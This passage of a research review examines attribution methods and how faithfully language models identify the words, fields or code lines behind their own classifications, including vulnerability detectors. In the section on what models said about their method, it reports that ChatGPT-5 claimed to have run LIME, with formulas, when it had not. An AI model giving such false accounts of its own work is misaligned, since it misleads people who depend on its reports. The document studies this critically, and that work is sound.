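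These figures understate how well the methods rank tokens. Calculated from the shares, AT2's average score for a relevant token was 3.3 times that for an irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 3.7 times at 4,000. The relevant tokens' total share fell mainly because the score was spread over more irrelevant text. Gradient size was much less informative, with a ratio of only 1.2 at 4,000 tokens.

A second test by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. When they deleted the 90% of tokens that AT2 scored lowest, Qwen3-14B still answered 56% of questions correctly, against 3.6% when all tokens had equal scores. But the large total score on irrelevant text is a serious problem when token scores are added up into line scores, because long irrelevant lines receive more of it.

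Zhang and colleagues propose another method, which learns how much extra attention to each token would make the answer more likely. It was the best method in the test, but it placed only 42% of its score on relevant text for inputs of 1,000 tokens and 19% for inputs of 4,000.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) examine a different weakness of SHAP in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* Their detectors take measurements of Windows programs as input, such as the frequencies of byte values, rather than lines of code. SHAP must fill in the measurements it treats as missing. Drawing them from other files can create combinations that no real program would have. Drawing them only from files that match the known measurements avoids this, but then SHAP assigns importance to measurements the detector never uses if they help predict ones it does use.

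They prove that if m measurements carry exactly the same information and the detector uses only one, this second version gives each of them 1/m of the credit. In any order of revealing the measurements, the first of the m determines the rest and so receives all the credit, and each comes first in 1/m of the orders. The credit for a measurement the detector ignores can even change from positive to negative when the collection of files changes.

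Mohseni and colleagues added an exact copy of each of 20 measurements. The originals' total credit fell by about half, from 4.08 to 2.06, while the detector remained equally accurate. They describe the detector as fixed, but a tree-based detector can use an added copy only if the copy was included in its training. Some of the credit that moved to the copies may therefore have been correct.

Repeated code causes a similar problem. If any one of eight logging calls is enough to keep the logging classifier's score at 0.9, and the eight together add 0.8 to the score, each call has a Shapley value of 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. An unrelated line with a value of 0.15 would rank above all eight, although together they matter far more. The values are correct by definition, but a short list of the top-ranked lines would miss the main cause.

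### When the model writes before it answers

Unlike a small trained classifier, which computes a score directly from the input, a prompted language model may first write several paragraphs of reasoning, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, distinguishes the input's direct contribution from its contribution through this reasoning.

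Suppose a model reads `save_name`, writes "The copy has no bounds check" and answers "vulnerable" with a probability of 0.90. Deleting line 4 but keeping the written sentence might lower the probability only to 0.88, because the sentence already states the finding. If the model generates new reasoning from the shortened function, the probability might fall to 0.30. The direct effect of line 4 is then 0.02, and its total effect is 0.60. To find out whether the line drove the decision, an auditor usually needs the total effect, and so must have the model generate new reasoning for every altered input.

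Nguyen illustrates the difference with a translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective comes next, while "black" explains why that adjective is "noir". Both attributions are correct, but they answer different questions. A high score on the model's own words therefore doesn't show that the prompt had little influence, and Nguyen calls this mistaken inference the *self-attribution fallacy*.

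On 120 short factual questions, integrated gradients gave 29% of the total score to words the model had already written and 25% to the question. Most of the remainder went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed. The answers had at most 16 tokens, so these shares may be very different for long reasoning.

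Other methods attribute an answer to the model's reasoning. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry applied AT2 to the written thoughts of a small reasoning model and again found it about as accurate as the regressions, which take far more computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Across four reasoning models, the first and last steps appeared to have special influence, and the models seemed to draw on the original input again in the middle and later stages. A score for a reasoning step does not identify the line of code that led to it.

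### Do the scores help a reader predict the model?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put attributions into words and compared them with models' own explanations. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini was given one question and a model's answer, and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

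| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The sentence MExGen ranked first | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The word MExGen ranked first | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Attributed sentences were more useful than explanations written after the decision, but less useful than reasoning written before it. GPT-5-mini did not see the passage, so a quoted sentence also gave it facts from the passage. For Llama-3-8B, random sentences added 4.5 points, which suggests that most of the 16.9-point gain from attributed sentences came from choosing the right ones.

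Llama-3-8B's reasoning also added 18.2 points on average when GPT-5-mini used it to predict the other two models, so much of its value came from information about the passage rather than about Llama-3-8B. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from attributed sentences for Llama-3-8B fell to 3.9 points, compared with 1.6 for explanations written afterwards and 17.9 for reasoning. The advantage of attributions over explanations written afterwards therefore depended heavily on which model used them. The study did not test human readers.

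## How well do models pick the words and sentences behind their own decisions?

A language model can often identify parts of a text that affected its decision, but methods that rerun the model on altered copies of the text usually find parts that affected it more. Most of the evidence comes from tests on film reviews, lesson transcripts and database records. In these tests, the same language model usually makes the decision and picks the parts that affected it.

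### Studies from 2023 and 2024

The first results were encouraging. Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's word scores for 100 film reviews with those from two attribution methods run on ChatGPT, leave-one-out and LIME. When ChatGPT gave the label first, its scores matched LIME on comprehensiveness (both 0.27) and beat leave-one-out (0.20). Sufficiency was similar for all three, at 0.22 for ChatGPT's scores, 0.20 for LIME and 0.23 for leave-one-out. LIME needed an average of 183 extra runs per review, whereas ChatGPT produced its scores along with the label.

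This tie is weak evidence, because both attribution methods relied on ChatGPT's coarse stated confidence. Removing a single word left that confidence unchanged for 54.5% of words under this prompt, and for 82.6% under the prompt that asked for the scores first. This coarseness affects LIME less than leave-one-out, because LIME deletes several words at a time.

Madsen and colleagues tested five open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and found that none was consistently best. They asked each model for the important words, redacted them and checked whether the model could no longer answer, as expected if the list was right. Llama2-70B's lists passed this test on two of four tasks. One was judging whether one text implies another, and the other was answering questions about short artificial stories in which, to a human reader, only a person and a place matter. On film reviews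 Llama2-70B did poorly, while Mistral 7B did far better than every other model. The labels 70B and 7B give model size in billions of parameters, the values a network learns in training.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) had three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters classify 200 titles of food-recall notices by type of hazard and 200 film-review excerpts by sentiment. They then asked each model for the phrases that had most influenced its answer, requesting as many as human annotators had marked. They compared these selections with the annotations and with the models' own attention and gradients, and concluded that the selections could agree well with human judgement without fully or accurately following the decision process.

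All three models were weak at classifying the recall notices, with an average F1 of 0.30 to 0.36. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. When a classifier is poor, an explanation of its decisions can look right to a person because it describes the task rather than how the classifier made those decisions.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) separated these two possibilities. In one task, models decided whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, five children chase a ball in the first sentence and ten children play in the second. Annotators marked "five" and "ten" as the reason for the contradiction. GPT-4 Turbo picked "children" and "ten", and Llama-3-8B picked "children" and "playing",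 neither of which the annotators had marked.

Over the whole task, GPT-4 Turbo's picks matched the annotators' with an F1 of up to 0.56, against 0.27 for random words. But the researchers had told the models the correct label, so even a model that classifies badly could do well on this comparison. To test faithfulness, they masked the words that a model had picked for its own predicted label and counted how often the label changed. Words picked by prompting generally did worse on this test than words picked by attention and gradient methods.

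They also found that some of the failures may come from the models' poor performance on the task rather than from poor word selection. Without extra training, the open models labeled about a third of the sentence pairs correctly, which is chance level with three labels, and some gave the same label whatever the input. Deleting words can't change a label that doesn't depend on the input, so even an excellent selector would fail the deletion test. Training the models on the task made both the prompted selections and the attribution methods more faithful.

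The four studies disagree partly because they define success differently. Suppose masking the selected words changes a model's answer from "contradiction" to "follows". Fayyaz and colleagues would count this as a success, but Madsen and colleagues would count it as a failure because they wanted the model to say that it could no longer tell. Huang and colleagues would measure how much the model's stated confidence had changed.

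The studies also treat errors differently. Madsen and colleagues discarded every text that the model had misclassified, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues asked about whatever label the model had predicted. If a model is right a third of the time, Madsen's rule discards two thirds of the cases and keeps many lucky guesses. The tasks also differ, because a decision about a story with two relevant words is easy to explain, while a film review may contain five adjectives that each support the same label. The model's list of words can fail if it misses one of them.

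### Ten sentences from a mathematics lesson

Bueno and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, using transcripts of 1,230 lesson segments of about 15 minutes each. Nine language models each rated the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. In a separate prompt, each model then received the segment with the rating it had given and chose ten sentences for the deletion test.

For comparison, Bueno and colleagues trained eight encoders on 4,775 other segments. Encoders are smaller networks that read a text, and these output a rating. They used SHAP to choose the ten sentences for each encoder. The table shows the six models for which they also deleted random sentences of matching length. The falls are totals after ten deletions, and the last column shows how widely each model's ratings varied between segments.

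| Model giving the rating | Selector | Fall, chosen sentences | Fall, random sentences | Standard deviation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Itself | 0.39 | −0.04 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 0.17 | −0.08 | 1.60 |
| Mistral Small | Itself | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

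The language models gave whole-number ratings, so Qwen3 235B's 0.39 is equivalent to a net 39 one-point drops in rating per 100 segments, and Mistral Small's 0.03 to a net three. The other six language models scored between 0.09 and 0.21, without a random baseline. Size made no clear difference, since Qwen3 4B reached 0.21 and Llama 3.1 70B only 0.09.

These averages may understate how well the models chose, because rises and falls in the ratings cancel out. The prompt asked for evidence of both good and poor feedback, and deleting evidence of poor feedback should raise a rating. Qwen3 235B's average rating was only 2.8, so many of its choices may have been evidence of poor feedback.

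The prompt also described the rating to the models as an expert's, although it came from a model. A language model that followed the prompt literally would have picked the sentences that an expert in teaching should care about. The study therefore measures how well a judgement about teaching predicts the model's own behaviour. A prompt that asked about the model's own rating might have produced different lists.

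The ranking of the sentences was less informative than which sentences were selected. For Qwen3 235B, the tenth deletion contributed 0.14 of the total fall of 0.39, although the model had ranked that sentence least influential of the ten. For BERT large, the sentence SHAP ranked first contributed 0.08 and the tenth only 0.014, as one would expect from a good ranking.

### Was SHAP more faithful?

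Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are substantially more faithful than the language models' choices. The main comparison can't establish this because they computed SHAP only for the encoders. Each selector worked on a different classifier, so a large fall after deletion may reflect either a good selection or a classifier that reacts strongly to deletions. Deleting a language model's own choices produced the largest fall in the study, 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the best encoder with SHAP.

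The encoders are also odd classifiers to compare with, because most of them had learned to give nearly every segment a rating close to the middle of the scale. Their average errors were 0.96 to 1.00 points, no better than the 0.96 from always guessing the same rating. SHAP may have described these classifiers accurately, but they had learned little about feedback. The language models had larger average errors, from 1.02 to 1.98 points, although their ratings varied more between segments.

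This difference in spread favours SHAP. If we subtract the random fall from each total and divide by the standard deviation of the model's ratings, the three encoders score between 0.51 and 0.71. All three language models score lower, with Qwen3 235B at 0.38, Llama 3.1 8B at 0.16 and Mistral Small at 0.02. So which method wins depends on whether we measure the falls in rating points or in standard deviations. Neither calculation solves the basic problem that the classifiers differ.

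The low overlap between SHAP's selections and the language models' is also inconclusive, because SHAP chose sentences to explain an encoder's rating, while the language models chose them to explain a rating they attributed to an expert. In a random sample of choices, the language models' picks included "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side", while SHAP's included "635." and "1, 2, 3." Only the first looks like feedback, but an encoder may well respond to bare numbers.

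A second experiment by Bueno and colleagues provides better evidence. They swapped the selections to test both selectors on the same classifier. Deleting the language models' selections changed the encoders' ratings much less than deleting SHAP's. The language models were therefore poor at finding what drove the encoders, as expected, since they judged the text without observing the classifier.

In the other direction, deleting the sentence that SHAP had ranked first for an encoder often greatly changed a language model's rating, while later deletions added little. This suggests that some sentences matter to both kinds of model and that the language models did not rank them first. The researchers describe this result in words and curves, without a random baseline for the swapped selections. Running SHAP on the language models themselves would have been a more direct test, but it would have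 required many more runs of a very large model for each of the 1,230 segments.

### Deciding whether two records match

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test on shorter inputs. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, a record for a Nikon D850 and a record for a Nikon D750 describe different cameras. Each record has several fields, such as the model name and the sensor, and a field may contain many words.

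ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B judged pairs of records from ten datasets. In the same reply, each model scored every field or word by its contribution to the decision. The researchers then deleted the highest-scoring 10%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the fields or words, measured the model's F1 each time and calculated the area under the curve. A smaller area means the model better identified the fields or words behind its decisions.

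The study tested three prompts. The first described only the task and the answer format, the second asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third included ten worked examples with scores. The study also ran two attribution methods, Lemon and CERTA, on the same language models. Lemon adapts LIME to records. CERTA finds a third record that would get the opposite label, copies its values into one of the two original records, and counts how often changing each field was needed to flip the decision.

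The table shows the average area over the ten datasets when the models scored whole fields.

| Classifier | Plain prompt | Step-by-step | Worked examples | Lemon | CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The attribution methods did better than the models' own scores in every row. With single words, the models' scores gave areas of 0.13 to 0.29, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 for the attribution methods (lower is better). Some published columns for the attribution methods are identical for different models or units. This looks like a copying error, so the exact figures may be wrong, but the columns that do not repeat show the same gap.

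CERTA had an advantage similar to MExGen's in the summarisation tests, because it builds its scores from label flips and the test gives higher scores for label flips. Lemon, which fits a simple formula instead, also beat the models. The study has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much better than chance the models' own rankings were, but this doesn't affect the comparison between selectors.

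Worked examples improved the average for all three models. On whole fields, the gains were statistically significant for ChatGPT-5 and Llama but not for Claude. The paper also reports that step-by-step reasoning significantly improved field scores for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, but the averages it gives got slightly worse, rising from 0.23 to 0.24 and from 0.29 to 0.32 (lower is better). On single words, reasoning improved both models' averages.

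It is unclear what the worked examples taught the models. When Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT examples in which the word "the" scored 0.163, it tended to give "the" the same score in new reviews. They regard this as a flaw because the model was imitating somebody else's explanations. In entity resolution, examples could similarly improve a model's selections by showing which kinds of field usually decide a match, even if the model knew nothing about the particular decision.

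The rankings also changed with the prompt. Across prompts, ChatGPT-5's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.66, and Claude's had 0.31 to 0.37. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because changing a model's prompt in effect makes it a different classifier. But the models were also inconsistent in a way that the prompt can't explain. When the researchers averaged a model's word scores within each field, the resulting order of fields had almost no relation to the order the model gave directly. CERTA's two orders also agreed only modestly, at 0.15 to 0.35, so averaging word scores may be a poor way to rank fields.

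Records with many fields were the hardest. On an artificial dataset with 210 fields per pair, the area rose to 0.61–0.69 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.39–0.42 for Claude, compared with 0.12–0.14 for CERTA. ChatGPT-5 and Claude had less trouble with long text alone. On two datasets of cameras and watches, which had around 200 words but only seven fields, their areas stayed at or below 0.19. A 200-line function is more like the 210-field records than the long product descriptions, because a selector has to compare many separate units.

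Claude's explanations also appeared to be much less faithful when its decision was wrong. Under the plain and step-by-step prompts, the area was almost half a point larger for wrong decisions than for correct ones. With worked examples the gap shrank to 0.09, and the other two models showed almost no gap. This would worry engineers, who mostly want explanations of mistakes. But the result is ambiguous if the researchers calculated F1 against the true labels, because deleting the fields that caused a mistake could then correct it and raise F1, giving a good selection a bad score.

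### What the models said about their method

After collecting the scores, Teofili and colleagues asked each model to describe precisely how it had calculated them, and read 20 replies per model. Claude consistently described a rule of thumb that counts fields that agree between the records toward a match and fields that differ against it, with more weight on fields that usually identify an item. It compared this rule with LIME but stated that it had not run LIME.

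ChatGPT-5 usually wrote that it had run LIME and gave the formulas. It had not run LIME, which requires repeated runs of the model, since it produced the scores in a single reply. In several other replies, it described its scores as "illustrative placeholders" or the result of a rule. Llama's stated method changed from record to record and included word similarity, word frequency and alphabetical distance.

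These accounts are themselves self-explanations, so they may be as unreliable as the scores. Claude at least describes a procedure that a model could follow in one reply. Anyone could use it to judge the records without knowing which model had made the decision. If the account is accurate, Claude's scores would be right whenever Claude decides as a sensible person would, and wrong whenever it relies on something unexpected.

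The models' choices were still useful as a shortlist. Teofili and colleagues built a method called Ellmer, which collects the top-scored fields or words from all three prompts, keeps the ones that appear most often and runs CERTA or Lemon on those alone. It starts with half of the fields, or with five words, and adds more if the models gave the shortlisted items too little of the total score.

With CERTA, Ellmer reached average areas of 0.03 to 0.06, close to CERTA's own 0.03 to 0.04, and reduced the cost by up to a factor of ten by the paper's more cautious estimate. The models had therefore usually included the influential items among their top choices, even though they ranked them badly. The researchers did not compare these choices with a random shortlist of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the models' choices. When a record has only three or four fields,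 a random half will often include the important one.

### Edits that reverse the decision

A model can also explain a decision by editing the input to reverse its own label. Researchers call the edited text a *counterfactual*. A tester can check it by giving it back to the model and seeing whether the label reverses.

Early results on edits were mixed. Madsen and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Mistral could reliably edit film reviews to reverse their own labels, but not the texts in the other three tasks, and that Falcon did badly in all four. Randl and colleagues were more positive about edits than about lists of phrases. They found that edits could be faithful and stay close to the original text if the prompt suited the task and someone checked each edit.

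*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten models from two families to make the effect of size easier to see. The table shows how often a model's edit reversed that model's own label under the basic prompt. In the entailment task, the model judged whether a statement follows from a short text.

| Model | Film reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 22% |
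| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all models, tasks and prompts, the flip rate rose by an average of about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The increase was much steeper among small models. From Qwen2.5 14B to 72B, more than two doublings, the rate rose by 13 points for film reviews and 9 for entailment. Flip rates can't exceed 100%, so the average can't be extended to much larger models.

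Teofili and colleagues ran the same kind of test on database records. When the models edited whole fields, ChatGPT-5's edits reversed the decision in 71–81% of cases and Claude's in 79–83%, depending on the prompt. CERTA's edits always reversed it, as expected, because the method finds them by running the classifier until the label flips.

Models often edited fields that they had not scored highly. The edited fields held between 6% and 78% of a model's total score, depending on the model and prompt. For single words, the share was 3–25%. A model's scores and its edit can explain the same decision differently without either being wrong, because changing a low-scoring field may be enough to reverse a match. But if 94% or more of the score falls on fields that the edit leaves alone, a reader can't tell from the two explanations what the decision depended on.

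Larger models may flip their own labels more often because they are better at identifying what drives their own decisions, or because they write and classify better. To reverse the label of a negative film review, a model only has to write something any competent reader would call positive and then classify it as positive. A very small model can fail at either step. Having one model edit texts for another would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study did not test this.

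One of its prompts comes closer to testing whether a model can pick the words behind its decision. The prompt asked the model to list the words that had caused the label, then reverse the label by changing only words from that list. If the list contains the evidence behind the decision, changing those words should be enough. The restriction did not consistently lower the flip rate on film reviews, which fell from 94% to 83% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 80% to 94% for Llama 3.1 8B.

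The same prompt also produced the edits that stayed closest to the original in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the edits that fell most often on evidence marked by human annotators in 15. But a prompt that kept the original label and the request for an edit in one conversation had the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20, more than any other prompt. An auditor who chose a prompt by how sensible its edits looked could therefore end up with the less faithful one.

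### Can a model flip its label without knowing its decision boundary?

High flip rates can be consistent with an earlier paper, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), although they seem to contradict it. A decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get the other. To know where the boundary lies, a model would have to know how small a change is enough to cross it. A flip rate doesn't test this, because a large edit can change the label even when the input is far from the boundary.

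The logging classifier shows how both findings can hold. Suppose a selector replaces the whole body of `save_name` with `return 0;`. The label changes to "safe", so the edit passes the flip test. But it removes the buffer, the copy and both logging calls at once, so an engineer couldn't tell which of them mattered. The smallest line deletion that flips the label removes only lines 3 and 5.

A selector limited to small edits, with no information about the classifier's decision boundary, could instead make an edit that doesn't flip the decision. For example, it might add the missing bounds check, which would leave the logging classifier's score at 0.9. A model can therefore have a high flip rate when it edits freely and still fail when it has to find the smallest edit that flips the decision.

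Edits to film reviews can also change more than necessary. In one example from the 2026 study's prompts, the original review says a film is dull and predictable and failed to engage the audience. The edited version calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Because the edit reverses every criticism, it can't show whether reversing just one would have changed the model's label. With database records, a model can turn any pair into a match by copying one record over the other.

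The study measured how much text the models changed. Under the basic prompt, Qwen2.5 72B's edits to film reviews differed from the originals by about 22% on a scale where 0% means an identical text, and Llama 3.1 70B's by about 12%. The models therefore did not write entirely new reviews, but smaller edits might also have worked, and the paper explicitly does not claim to have found the smallest possible ones.

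A tester can look for unnecessary changes by undoing them one at a time and running the classifier after each. If the label stays reversed when a word returns to its original form, the edit didn't need that change. An edit with ten changes takes ten more runs, and repeating the process on the remaining changes leads to an edit in which no single change can be undone without losing the reversal. This may not be the smallest possible edit, because a different set of words might have reversed the label with fewer changes. But it separates the changes that were needed to reverse the label from those the model made only because they fitted the new label.

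## Which lines do code classifiers rely on, and can language models find them?

Most deletion tests of language models' choices have used ordinary text or database records. Research on code has instead focused on whether the lines behind a vulnerability detector's label also contain the flaw. A language model that explains a "vulnerable" label will probably point to the flaw, but its explanation is faithful only if the detector also relied on the flaw.

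The following C function joins a first and a last name. The call to `xmalloc` reserves memory and stops the program if none is left.

```c
1  char *full_name(const char *first, const char *last) {
2      /* TODO: support middle names */
3      char *out = xmalloc(strlen(first) + 1);
4      strcpy(out, first);
5      strcat(out, last);
6      return out;
7  }
```

Line 3 reserves only enough memory for the first name, so line 5 writes the last name past the end of that memory. Line 5 is the *triggering line*, where the flaw takes effect. Line 3 is the *fixing line*, because a patch would change it to reserve room for both names. Suppose a detector gives this function a score of 0.85 and labels it "vulnerable", mainly because many vulnerable functions in its training data contained "TODO" comments.

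### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues measure how well a detector's influential lines match the flawed ones. They compute their score, Detection Alignment, in four steps:

1. An attribution method gives every token a relevance score. They tried attention weights, relevance propagation and integrated gradients.
2. They add up the token scores in each line and rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1.
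3. An answer key gives 1 to each line known to be flawed and 0 to every other line.
4. For each line, they take the smaller and the larger of its relevance and its answer-key value. The score is the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger ones.

If r is a line's relevance and g its value in the answer key, then

Detection Alignment = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

This is a "fuzzy" version of Jaccard overlap, in which a line can belong partly to the set of influential lines. Suppose the seven lines of `full_name` have relevances of 0.1, 1.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the answer key gives line 3 a 1 and every other line a 0. The smaller of the two values for each line add up to 0.3 and the larger add up to 2.5, so the alignment is 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12. Vulnerable functions that the detector misses count as 0 in the average.

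The researchers trained three detectors, all based on small language models for code, on each of three datasets. They tested all of them on BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from open-source projects. One detector, LineVul, learned almost nothing from the PrimeVul dataset, so the table omits that combination.

| Training data | Detector | F1 | Attention, first layer | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
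|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
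| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without a flaw drive most of these predictions. The clearest cases are LineVul and CodeT5 trained on BigVul, which have an F1 above 0.9 but an alignment of about 0.1.

An alignment of 0.1 is close to what an uninformative method would get. A method that gave every line a relevance of 1 would get an alignment equal to the share of lines that are flawed. *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski, 2025) reports that the median share of flawed lines in BigVul's vulnerable functions is 7%.

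A detector can rely on the flawed line and still have a low alignment, though. In a 20-line function where the flawed line has a relevance of 1 and the others have 0.5 each, the alignment is 1 / (1 + 9.5), or 0.095, even though the flawed line ranks first. Alignment is lower when relevance is spread over many lines, as attention weights often are.

The alignment scores are also a poor way to compare detectors, because they depend on how many vulnerable functions each one catches. About 5.6% of the test functions are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have an F1 of 0.11. The three detectors trained on Devign have about the same F1. If they flag nearly everything, they miss few vulnerable functions, and this keeps their average alignment up. Missed functions explain only part of the near-zero scores for PrimeVul. A detector with an F1 of 0.29 must catch at least 17%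 of the vulnerable functions, and an alignment of 0.1 on those alone would give an average of 0.017.

In one example, a CodeBERT detector trained on Devign correctly flagged a function whose flaw was a call to `strcpy`, but its high-relevance lines included a call to `memcpy` four lines later. `memcpy` occurs 766 times in Devign's 10,018 vulnerable functions, while `strcpy` appears in only 36 of those functions. The detector may therefore have learned from its training data to associate `memcpy` with flaws. Confirming this would also require knowing how often `memcpy` occurs in Devign's safe functions.

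### What lowers a detector's score

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) both ran deletion tests and compared the influential parts of the code with the flaw. They applied ten attribution methods to seven detectors, which are older and smaller networks than CodeBERT, and used only functions that the detectors had correctly flagged.

The table shows results for the seven tokens that LIME ranked highest. Coverage is the share of tokens in the fixing lines that are among these seven, and the last column shows what coverage would be if all seven were in those lines. SARD is a collection of mostly artificial test programs.

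| Detector and data | Fall in score, LIME | Fall in score, random | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, random | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenLSTM, SARD | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| SySeVR, SARD | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| VulDeePecker, SARD | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| TokenLSTM, BigVul | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| SySeVR, BigVul | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
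| VulDeePecker, BigVul | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

In every row, altering the tokens LIME selected lowered the score far more than altering random ones, so the detector depended on at least some of LIME's tokens. But these tokens were in the fixing lines only slightly more often than random tokens, and for two detectors on BigVul there was no difference.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that deletion scores are unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. This follows if an explanation is supposed to locate the flaw, but the deletion score is the relevant measure for an engineer who wants to know what the detector depends on. For that engineer, the low coverage is evidence that the detector depends on something other than the flaw. Some of the gap on BigVul may come from lines wrongly labeled as flawed or not flawed, because tracing flawed lines from patches is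 unreliable.

The researchers also made 100 random edits to each function, each changing one to three tokens or graph nodes. Depending on the detector, between 43% and 90% of the edits that flipped the label touched no labelled line. Irrelevant edits can therefore change the label, but the percentages are hard to interpret. Labelled lines are often a small part of a function, so most random edits miss them anyway. It would be fairer to compare these percentages with the share of all edits that touched no labelled line.

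### Comments, cut-offs and counts

Al Debeyan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to LineVul, which detected 937 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions in its BigVul test set. They counted a line as contributing to the label if the sum of its token scores was positive. 62% of the flawed lines contributed. In 39% of the functions, at least one comment also contributed, although comments have no effect on what a program does.

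The threshold is generous, because a line with a tiny positive total counts as much as the most influential one. If most other lines also had positive totals, 62% would be no better than chance, and the paper does not report how many did. The comment result has the same weakness, but it led the researchers to discover that some supposed fixes had changed only comments. When they removed all comments and then dropped the vulnerable functions that no longer differed from their patched versions, the number of vulnerable functions fell from 10,900 to 7,716. After this cleaning, which also added patched functions as safe examples, the share of flawed lines that contributed rose to 68%.

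They also found that LineVul keeps only the first 512 tokens of a function, and that about 69% of BigVul's flawed lines are beyond that point. Lines past the cut-off have no influence on the label. A language model that receives the whole function can still name one of them as influential, and its explanation would look convincing to anyone who did not know about the limit. An auditor should therefore check a classifier's input limit before asking for influential lines.

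A classifier can depend on properties of a whole function rather than on any particular line. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier on 23 simple measurements of each function, such as its number of loops or return statements. On PrimeVul, its F1 was 20.3 out of 100, close to the 20.7 of the best of five fine-tuned language models. With only the number of local variables, the classifier reached over 90% of the F1 it had with all 23 measurements.

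The researchers compared functions with earlier and later versions from the same projects to find out whether the language models depended on similar information. Changes in the measurements accounted for 25% to 42% of the variation in score changes in three mid-sized models, but almost none in the two larger ones. Real code changes alter many things at once, so the measurements may be proxies for something else the mid-sized models depend on.

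If a detector responds to the number of local variables, "this function has many local variables" would be a better explanation than any list of lines. Suppose each of ten declarations adds 0.05 to the score. Deleting any one of them has the same small effect, so a selector limited to three lines has to omit seven that matter equally.

### Does the label survive a repair?

A detector that recognises a flaw should change its label once someone fixes the flaw. Cheng and colleagues repaired vulnerable SARD functions by hand, in ways that differed from the repairs in the training data. The seven detectors classified only 10% to 32% of these functions correctly, 55 to 87 percentage points below their accuracy on the dataset's own repairs, apparently because they had learned what the usual repairs look like.

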